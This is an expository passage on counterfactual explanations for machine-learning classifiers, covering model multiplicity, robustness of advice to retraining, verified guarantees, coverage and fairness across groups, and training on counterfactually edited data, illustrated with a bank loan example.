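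A retrained model can give different predictions without being more accurate. Machine-learning researchers use the term model multiplicity for cases where several models fit the data about equally well but give different predictions. King and Zeng's model dependence arises from the same situation. Suppose that among past borrowers with a debt of 20, everyone who earned up to 40 defaulted and everyone who earned 60 or more repaid. A model that approves incomes above 45 and one that approves incomes above 55 both classify all these borrowers correctly, but they disagree about an income of 50. Training penalises a badly placed boundary only where it misclassifies a case, so the boundary can vary most where data are thin. In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of classifier on an income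 dataset and found that disagreement rose sharply as data density fell.

### How often the advice fails

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, trained five small networks on each of four datasets and searched for counterfactuals for their unfavourable predictions. They checked each counterfactual on 200 changed versions of its network. Some versions had new random starting weights, a different architecture or resampled training data, and others had only tiny changes to the weights. Counterfactuals from Wachter's method stayed valid in 52% to 68% of these checks, depending on the dataset.

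Retraining the networks from new starting weights changed only 4.6% of their predictions for ordinary test cases. Counterfactual explanations failed far more often because the search for them stops just past the decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary is enough to reverse the prediction.

A bank could look for an alternative that many models accept, but there may not be one within the applicant's reach. In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) trained 24 linear models on German credit data and limited how much an applicant's data could change. On average, a single model accepted some alternative within the limit in 92.5% of cases, but all 24 models accepted the same alternative in only 57.2%. Raising the limit from 2 to 5 increased the success rate of Jabbari's method to 99.7%.

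Agreement among known models may also not extend to new ones. Jabbari searched for the nearest alternatives that 12 networks all accepted, then tested them on 50 others. At most 2% of these alternatives were accepted by all 50, though a single rejection counted as failure. On data about Polish companies, Jabbari's method set a distance limit and used the room within it to raise the lowest score that any of the 12 networks gave. At the larger of two limits, 88% of its alternatives were accepted by all 50 new networks.

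### Equal accuracy, different boundaries

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied how much models of similar accuracy differ in how easily their predictions change. They used pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image or text into a list of numbers z, called its representation. They froze the encoders, meaning they left them unchanged, and trained a linear classifier, or head, on the representations.

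The search starts at z and aims for the class with the second-highest score. It follows the gradient that raises this score, stays within a fixed distance of z, and stops when the prediction changes or the steps run out. All models tested on the same dataset had the same distance limit, step size and maximum number of steps.

The researchers related the results to two measures. The first is the estimated distance to the decision boundary, calculated with the earlier rule for linear regions, which divides the gap between the two highest class scores by the length of that gap's gradient. The second is target-class support, measured by the distance from z to the 20th-nearest example of the target class. A smaller distance means more support.

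For each dataset, Gemou and colleagues compared the two encoders with the closest accuracy. The flip rate is the share of searches that changed the prediction:

| Data | Encoders | Difference in accuracy | Difference in flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 point | 65 points |
| Geometric shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 point | 53 points |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 point | 27 points |
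| Film reviews (IMDb) | BERT, RoBERTa | 0 points | 19 points |
| Film posters with plot summaries | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 2 points | 15 points |

Some of these differences may arise because each encoder has its own scale, so the same distance can be a large move in one representation space and a small one in another.

Retraining only the head avoids this problem because the representations stay the same. Gemou and colleagues trained several heads on each encoder, changing only the random starting weights. With BERT on film reviews, the heads had the same accuracy to two decimal places, but their flip rates differed by up to 33 points. The range was only 6 points for ViT on chest X-rays but reached 59 points for one combination of encoders on the posters and summaries. So even a small update to the last layer can change which nearby alternatives a search finds.

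The search may still account for some of this variation. Doubling every weight in a head leaves its predictions and boundary unchanged but doubles the length of each gradient step, so on a head with small weights the search may run out of steps before it reaches the boundary. However, the ranking of models stayed broadly the same under other optimisers, including one that adjusts its step lengths.

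A counterfactual can also change the prediction but lie far from any example of the target class. Gemou and colleagues therefore classified flips that end near such examples as supported and the rest as unsupported. Models with higher flip rates generally had more supported flips. Boundary distance predicted whether a search would succeed much better than accuracy did, and adding support improved the prediction further.

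These searches change the representation z, not the picture or the review. There may be no real input with the new representation, so even a supported flip doesn't give an alternative that anyone could look at or read. The experiment also measures how easily each model's prediction changes, not whether an alternative found for one model works on another.

### Whether supported alternatives last longer

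Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested whether counterfactuals transfer between models on two credit datasets. They compared two methods that look for the smallest change, one of them Growing Spheres, with an autoencoder search that stays near the data. They then checked the counterfactuals on other linear models and random forests of similar accuracy. The autoencoder's counterfactuals stayed valid most often in every comparison except the transfer from a random forest to linear models on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications.

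The borrowers whom the model correctly approved mostly paid on time, and the autoencoder's alternatives followed this pattern. Another method often left late payments unchanged and altered something else. But support from the training data didn't always keep an alternative valid. When the researchers tested alternatives generated for a linear model on random forests, using HELOC, no more than about 15% of any method's alternatives remained valid.

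Supported alternatives also required larger changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues state that with a perfect autoencoder, a supported alternative requires a change at most twice as large as the smallest one. This is easy to show if the supported point nearest to the smallest-change alternative is also approved. The applicant is herself a supported point, at distance c from that alternative, so the nearest supported point is at most c from it and at most 2c from her. Without that condition, the bound can fail. In the earlier example where every borrower's debt was half their income, the supported alternative was six times as far away as the unrestricted one, with the change in each feature divided by that feature's MAD.

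Tan and colleagues' method, DensityFlow, estimates density by training a network to tell real cases from uniform random noise. The gap between its scores for "target class" and "noise" rises with the density of the target class, so a generator can use this gap to move an input towards denser regions. The table shows the average share of the seven classifiers that gave the target answer:

| Data | DensityFlow | Without the density term | Without querying the seven classifiers | Best other method |
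|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 90% | 82% | 77% | 75% |
| Recidivism | 73% | 64% | 70% | 61% |
| HELOC | 76% | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| Blood donation | 66% | 50% | 53% | 51% |

Removing the density term lowered the share on every dataset, although on the income data and HELOC the drop was smaller than the variation between runs. The full method also queries the seven classifiers during training, so its results don't show how it would perform on models it hadn't queried. The results without these queries are closer to what a bank would face after retraining, and there DensityFlow's lead over the best other method shrinks to 2 points on the income data. Tan and colleagues warn that a preference for dense regions could disadvantage rare but legitimate cases and groups with little historical data.

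An alternative can have good support and still be too close to the boundary to survive retraining. Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, tested a method that looks only for plausible alternatives. With logistic regression on diabetes data, its alternatives remained valid under just 37% of the retrained models. Random shifts in the boundary should leave at least half of the alternatives valid, so this rate suggests that retraining mostly moved the boundary in one direction.

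Their own method learns where data lie at each level of agreement among 40 retrained models, and lets the user set a minimum level. On the same diabetes data, a minimum of 0.7 raised acceptance to nearly 100% among 30 models the method had not used, but the alternatives were about two and a half times as far from the original input.

### Guarantees for a limited set of models

Some methods can prove that an alternative will stay valid, but only for a defined set of future models. Suppose that in the loan formula, 0.08 × income − 0.10 × debt − 2.0, retraining can move each weight by at most 0.005 and the constant by at most 0.1. For an income of 50 and a debt of 20, the score can then be anywhere from −0.45 to 0.45, so the bank can't promise approval. The least favourable formula is 0.075 × income − 0.105 × debt − 2.1. With a debt of 20, its score is positive only for incomes above 56, so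 an applicant earning 40,000 needs a rise of just over 16,000, instead of 10,000, to be certain of approval after any such retraining.

In a network with several layers, a program can calculate the lowest and highest possible value at each layer and pass them on to the next. The resulting limits contain every possible output but may be too wide, so a failed check doesn't prove that the alternative is fragile.

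Meyer, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness Under Data Shift*, build this calculation into training. They train a classifier together with a generator of alternatives. They consider every model whose weights stay within a small distance of the current ones and that still gives the original input the same answer, and penalise the worst score any of these models could give an alternative. The guarantee held for 70% of test cases on HELOC, 81% on credit card data and 97% on data about online students. For the same joint training without verification, the figures were 26%, 0% and 0%.

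The difference was much smaller under ordinary retraining. With new starting weights, 88% to 94% of the verified method's alternatives stayed valid, compared with 82% to 92% without verification. Much of the durability therefore seems to come from training the classifier and generator together. On HELOC, two methods that search for alternatives after training kept 88% and 90% of them valid, and the verified method's alternatives were two to three times as far from the original input as theirs.

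Kostrzewa and Zięba show how little a guarantee for small weight changes can say about retraining. On breast cancer data, alternatives from a method called APΔS survived 94% of small random weight changes but only 11% of retrainings with new starting weights. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the retrained weights were outside the set it covers. On HELOC, the same method did well across all eight kinds of change, perhaps because the researchers had set it to withstand weight changes about six times as large:

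| Method on HELOC | Stayed valid | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 52% | 0.44 |
| APΔS, with a guarantee for small weight changes | 95% | 0.36 |
| Nearest training case | 83% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE, which requires agreement among retrained networks | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, which moves towards a training case with stable predictions around it | 100% | 0.96 |

### Models built to mislead an audit

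A model's owner can also exploit the instability of explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained networks that appear to treat two groups equally when an auditor compares how much each group would have to change. They shaped the networks so that gradient descent from the true input ends at a distant local minimum, while a search from a slightly altered input ends nearby. The owner can then alter the inputs of a favoured group in this way and give its members advice that is easier to follow.

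On data about violent crime in American communities, the average change required was 35.7 for majority-black communities and 35.3 for other communities, so the model looked fair. With the hidden alteration, the average for the other communities fell to 1.8. The model's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network. A check for isolated alternatives would not have exposed the manipulation, because the easier alternatives were less isolated than those of the ordinary network.

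Adding random noise to the starting point reduced the advantage from 20 times to 1.2 times, and the manipulated network's accuracy was then only 75.3%. Searching over fewer features and using smaller networks also helped, although the smaller networks were less accurate. An exact search should defeat this manipulation, because it returns the nearest alternative wherever it starts.

Even an exact search for the nearest counterfactual can give two similar people very different advice. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) describes a model that refuses everyone inside a circle. The nearest approval is on the left edge for a person just left of the centre, and on the right edge for a person just right of it. Any method that returns only the nearest alternative has this jump.

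Leofante and Potyka propose returning every alternative whose distance is within ε of the minimum. Suppose two people are less than ε/2 apart, and c is the nearest alternative for the first. The second person's minimum distance and distance to c each differ from the first person's by less than ε/2, so c is less than ε beyond the second person's minimum and appears on both lists. The full list can be infinite, so they select a small, varied subset. This subset was more stable than DiCE's alternatives in their experiments, but it lacks the full guarantee.

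### A test to run before giving advice

A bank can estimate how durable an alternative is by retraining its own model:

1. Fix the alternative before training any of the test models, and use none of them in the search.
2. Retrain the model about 30 times with different random seeds, keeping the data and settings the same. Train a further group on resampled or newer data.
3. Check that each version is about as accurate as the current one and still refuses the original application.
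4. Run each of these versions on the alternative, and report the share that approve it separately for each group.

If 27 of 30 versions trained with new seeds approve the alternative, the approval rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 97%. This estimate covers only the randomness of training, so the bank also needs the group of versions trained on different data. Kostrzewa and Zięba recommend reporting how many ordinary predictions each kind of retraining changes, how often the search finds no valid alternative, and how far the alternatives are from the original inputs.

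If few of the retrained models approve the alternative, that is a reason to look for one further from the boundary. If most approve it, the bank's next model is more likely to approve the applicant, but this agreement can't replace a check against repayment records, because models can also agree where there are no data.

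## What to do when the data do not cover the alternative

When the model approves an alternative but the training data contain few similar borrowers, the bank can withhold the alternative, give it with a stated limit, or ask a nearer question that it can answer from its data. Over time, it can also collect the missing cases or retrain the model. The best choice depends mainly on what the reader will do with the answer.

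### Withholding the alternative

Withholding the explanation makes most sense when the reader might act on the alternative and can't inspect the training data, as with most applicants and clinicians. But if a bank always withholds explanations when the data don't cover the alternative, applicants from groups poorly represented in the data will go without one most often.

A developer looking for faults most wants to see the unsupported alternatives, so her tools should show every valid alternative with its support score.

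Sometimes the application itself is missing information, and the bank should ask for it before explaining anything. Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, give the example of a classifier that approves when two numbers add up to at least 4. Both true values are 1, but the first is missing and a program fills it in as 2. Raising the second number to 2 then seems enough, but the true total is 3, so the classifier still refuses. In their experiments on four datasets, the advice worked on the true input in a median of 71% of cases when one value was missing, and 59% when three were. Search methods designed to withstand changes in the model did better, at 86% and 70%.

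### Stating the limit

The bank could write, "The model would have approved you with your present debt if your income had been just over 50,000, but we have few records of borrowers like that." An applicant whose file understates her income can still use this explanation to contest the refusal. A caption on an altered scan could warn the clinician that the changed patch may not look like disease.

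Researchers know little about whether readers would notice the problem without a warning. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 methods and found that developers had tested only 21% of them on users and compared only 7% with another method in user tests. Their questions for future studies include whether people can spot out-of-distribution alternatives.

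The closest evidence comes from a game in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022). Players fed imaginary aliens with five kinds of plant, without being told which combinations made the pack grow. After every second round, they saw what they could have chosen for a better result. One group was shown the closest alternative, and the other a case from the training data. Among the 74 players in the analysis, those who saw the closest alternatives had clearly larger packs in the last two of twelve rounds, although the researchers had expected the real cases to teach more. The groups rated their explanations about equally, and neither was better at naming the plants that mattered. More than half the players in each group reported no inconsistencies in the explanations.

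This is fair evidence that small changes make a model easier to learn. It doesn't show that unsupported advice is safe, because the model's predictions determined how fast the pack grew, so any alternative the model rated highly worked when a player tried it. A borrower's repayment, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the bank's model predicts. The question about inconsistencies also doesn't test whether people can recognise unsupported alternatives, since the players had never seen the training data.

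Evidence on whether counterfactuals help people is mixed. In one study, Kuhl and colleagues found that players did better with the closest alternatives than with no explanation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals helped people predict an AI system's decisions but didn't reliably make them more confident. Keane and colleagues report that "what if" explanations improved performance in an early experiment by Lim and colleagues, while Kuhl and colleagues report that the explanations made no difference in the same experiment.

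A pilot study in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found a notable mismatch between the usual measures of a good explanation and people's preferences. In studies that Keane and colleagues review, people preferred explanations with two or three changes over those with one. A bank should therefore test its wording on applicants and check whether they remember the limit and whether it affects their plans.

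### A nearer question and the applicant's letter

The data can often support an answer to a slightly different question. King and Zeng's data covered the step from autocracy to partial democracy far better than the step to full democracy, so a researcher could study the smaller step instead. A clinician who can't trust an altered scan can ask for the most similar real scan with a confirmed tumour. A developer can find where a fault begins by moving from well-covered inputs towards the unusual one until the model's answer changes.

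For the loan applicant, who earns 40,000 and owes 20,000, candidate A is 10,000 more income and candidate B is 8,000 less debt. A is closer to her present figures, but it is about six times as far from the nearest approved borrowers. The bank should choose B for her letter, after checking that borrowers near B who defaulted don't outnumber those who repaid. It could then write:

"Our model would have approved your application if your debt had been just under 12,000 instead of 20,000, with everything else the same. Most past borrowers with similar figures repaid their loans. We may change the model before you apply again, so we cannot promise approval."

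If most of the nearby borrowers defaulted, the bank should remove the second sentence and not present B as advice. It also can't call B the smallest change. It should keep A on file and disclose it if she disputes her recorded income.

A safety margin would make the advice more likely to hold after retraining, but could leave it less well supported by the data. If retraining can shift the loan formula by the amounts in the earlier example, the applicant needs a debt below about 8,500 to be certain of approval. On average, the three nearest approved borrowers are three times as far from that point as from B. The bank can mention the lower figure to an applicant who wants a margin, but it has less evidence about borrowers with so little debt.

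### Measuring explanatory coverage before deployment

A bank can find out in advance how often it will face this problem. Keane and Smyth define explanatory coverage as the share of cases that have an acceptable counterfactual explanation:

explanatory coverage = cases with an acceptable explanation / all cases

Under the basic measure, an acceptable explanation is a real case from another class that differs from the case being explained in at most two features. Coverage, the share of cases that have an explanation, depends on how close two values must be to count as the same. In a dataset of abalones, a kind of shellfish, almost no pairs qualified when values had to match exactly, but with a tolerance of 0.02, just over 20% of the cases had an explanation. In a dataset of 6,400 wines, coverage was 6% with real cases alone and almost 90% when the program could also build new ones.

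The newly built cases may be unsupported, so the bank needs a stricter definition of an acceptable alternative. It could require an alternative to be valid, change at most two features, leave age fixed, and lie within a set distance of several borrowers who repaid. It should then run its search on refused applications held out of training and count how many receive such an alternative. Keane and colleagues found that only 22% of the methods they surveyed had any coverage results. They also recommend reporting how many bad alternatives a method produces, using the local outlier factor to identify them for now.

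An overall coverage figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 820 of 1,000 refused applicants receive an acceptable explanation, so coverage is 82%. If 100 of the applicants are under 25 and only 40 of them receive one, coverage is 40% for that group and 87% for everyone else.

*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to compare groups. Equal effectiveness means that similar shares of each group can obtain the better decision, and equal choice of recourse means that each group has a similar number of workable options. The paper also mentions burden, which measures how large the required changes are for each group. Burden can mislead if the bank averages it only over people who received an explanation. In the example, the 40 young applicants with explanations might need changes no larger than anyone else's, but the average would leave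 out the other 60. The bank should report the share of applicants without an explanation next to the average burden.

Running an unrestricted search as well helps locate the cause. If both groups need similar changes in that search but not in the restricted one, the gap probably comes from sparse data or the support rule. If the gap appears in both searches, the model itself may require larger changes from young people. Ezzeddine and colleagues also built a search that rewards equal explanations across groups. An auditor should compare the groups before anyone applies such a search, because equalised explanations could hide a difference in the model.

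### Collecting the missing cases

Collecting new cases is the only remedy that adds evidence about outcomes. It comes too late for the current applicant but can help later ones. The bank could make small loans to some people with figures like candidate A's and record who repays. This would cost money and take years, and the bank would have to watch for borrowers who take on debt they can't afford. A hospital can collect follow-up results for patients with unusual scans, but it has to wait for cases of a rare disease to occur.

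A developer working with text has a much easier task, because a person can change a negative review into a positive one and know the right label by reading it. If a developer changes a value in a borrower's record from 40 to 50, no one can know whether that borrower would have repaid.

### Retraining on edited pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used such edits as training data in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid people to reverse the opinion in film reviews while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The training set contained 1,707 original reviews and an edited version of each. Words that stay the same, such as those about genre, then occur equally often with both labels, so the classifier is less likely to rely on them.

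They reported these accuracies for a Bi-LSTM, an older type of text network:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The combined set is twice as large as either of the others, so part of the gain may come from having more data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested this on sentence pairs. Edited pairs helped the model on data from other sources, but no more than a similar number of ordinary new examples did. They also sometimes made it worse on deliberately difficult cases. The paper still recommends edited pairs for finding gaps in test data, which a developer looking for faults needs to do.

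Training on edited examples can also make a model ignore words that matter. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a picture caption about two children eating pizza. "The two children are eating something" follows from the caption, and an editor makes the sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, so the model is less likely to learn to use it, although changing "two" to "three" would also have made the sentence false.

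Joshi and He analyse this in a simplified linear model. Let a be the share of the genuine signal that the edits cover, measured as a squared length. The error is the average squared difference from a model that uses all the genuine features and no others. Under their assumptions, the error is 1/6 for ordinary training and (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) for training on the edited pairs. If the edits cover a quarter of the signal, the error is 0.30, almost twice that of ordinary training. If they cover all of it, the error is zero. Joshi and He state that edited pairs do worse than ordinary training whenever a is below about 0.77, but this formula gives a break-even point of 0.5.

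They found the same pattern when they trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples of SNLI sentence pairs at a time:

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Models did best on the kind of edit they had trained on and did worse than ordinarily trained models on the others. But on yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on pairs with replaced words improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested. Training on more kinds of edit, with the total number of examples fixed, also raised accuracy on sentence pairs from other sources.

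Generated pairs are cheaper than human-edited ones and can be more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make looser edits to reviews. In some settings, these edits improved sentiment classifiers more than human-edited pairs did. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that training on 20,892 generated image-and-caption pairs improved a model's ability to match ordinary pictures with captions. Removing the pairs that people had labelled incorrectly made little difference.

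More recent results depend on the task and the generator. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), generated examples generally made models better at classifying human-edited texts by topic in several languages, but worse at judging how two sentences relate. Training on all the languages together still helped with the second task in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. *Macro* (2026) reports that its generator raised accuracy on two topic-classification datasets, while a simpler one lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%.

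*Macro* keeps only the alternatives for which the model already gives the target answer, and uses that answer as the label. This may be acceptable for topic labels, since a reader could check them. A bank that did the same would record candidate A as "repaid" because its model approves A. The retrained model would probably be more confident about A, and the support tests would find a new approved case at A, although nobody with A's figures had repaid a loan.

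### Training for plausible explanations

*Counterfactual Training* describes a way to use generated alternatives without adding them as successes. (Hase and colleagues used the same name for training on texts with words removed.) The program repeats these steps throughout training:

1. It picks some training cases, a random target class for each, and a real case from that class.
2. It searches for an alternative by gradient descent. It keeps the finished alternative, and also an early version in which no feature has changed much.
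3. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce a combined loss:

classification loss + λ₁ · (energy of the real case − energy of the alternative) + λ₂ · loss on the early version + λ₃ · (sum of squared energies)

Energy is again the negative of the network's raw score for the target class. The second term raises the scores of real target cases and lowers the scores of generated alternatives, so later searches should end closer to real cases. The third term trains the network to resist small misleading changes, and the last stops the energies from growing without limit. If a feature such as age must stay fixed, the program doesn't penalise an alternative for differing from the real case in that feature.

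The researchers compared this with ordinary training on four artificial datasets and five real ones. For the real data, the table shows how much closer the alternatives came to real target cases on average, how much the gap between the two distributions shrank, and how many searches found a valid alternative:

| Data | Reduction in average distance | Reduction in distribution gap | Valid: ordinary training | Valid: new method |
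|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | No clear change | 34% | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | 11% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 100% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | No clear change | 100% | 100% |

On the artificial data, the average distance fell by up to 59%, but neither measure clearly improved where the two classes overlapped. On another artificial set, shaped like two interlocking moons, only the average distance clearly improved. The plausibility figures cover only valid alternatives, so they leave out more than a quarter of the searches on the income and credit card data. The researchers point out that longer searches can find more valid alternatives. They don't regard the drop in valid alternatives as a fault, because the method deliberately removes implausible ones that require little change, but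 a bank would be unable to give an explanation to more of the applicants it refused.

With age fixed, reaching a valid alternative took 66% less change on Give Me Some Credit but 18% more on the credit card data. Accuracy on ordinary test cases stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. The method takes longer than ordinary training, although preliminary results suggest that engineers can apply it to an already trained network.

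None of this gives the bank repayment records for the gap between its groups of borrowers. It makes the model less likely to approve unusual applicants in that gap, which may be an improvement, but the model could also reject some who would have repaid. Engineers should compare approval rates and explanatory coverage for each group before and after retraining, and repeat the retraining test before giving advice.

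*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that recourse methods usually assume a fixed model. Retraining breaks that assumption. If a bank refuses an applicant in March and retrains its model in April, her explanation has to come from the March version, so the bank must keep that version.
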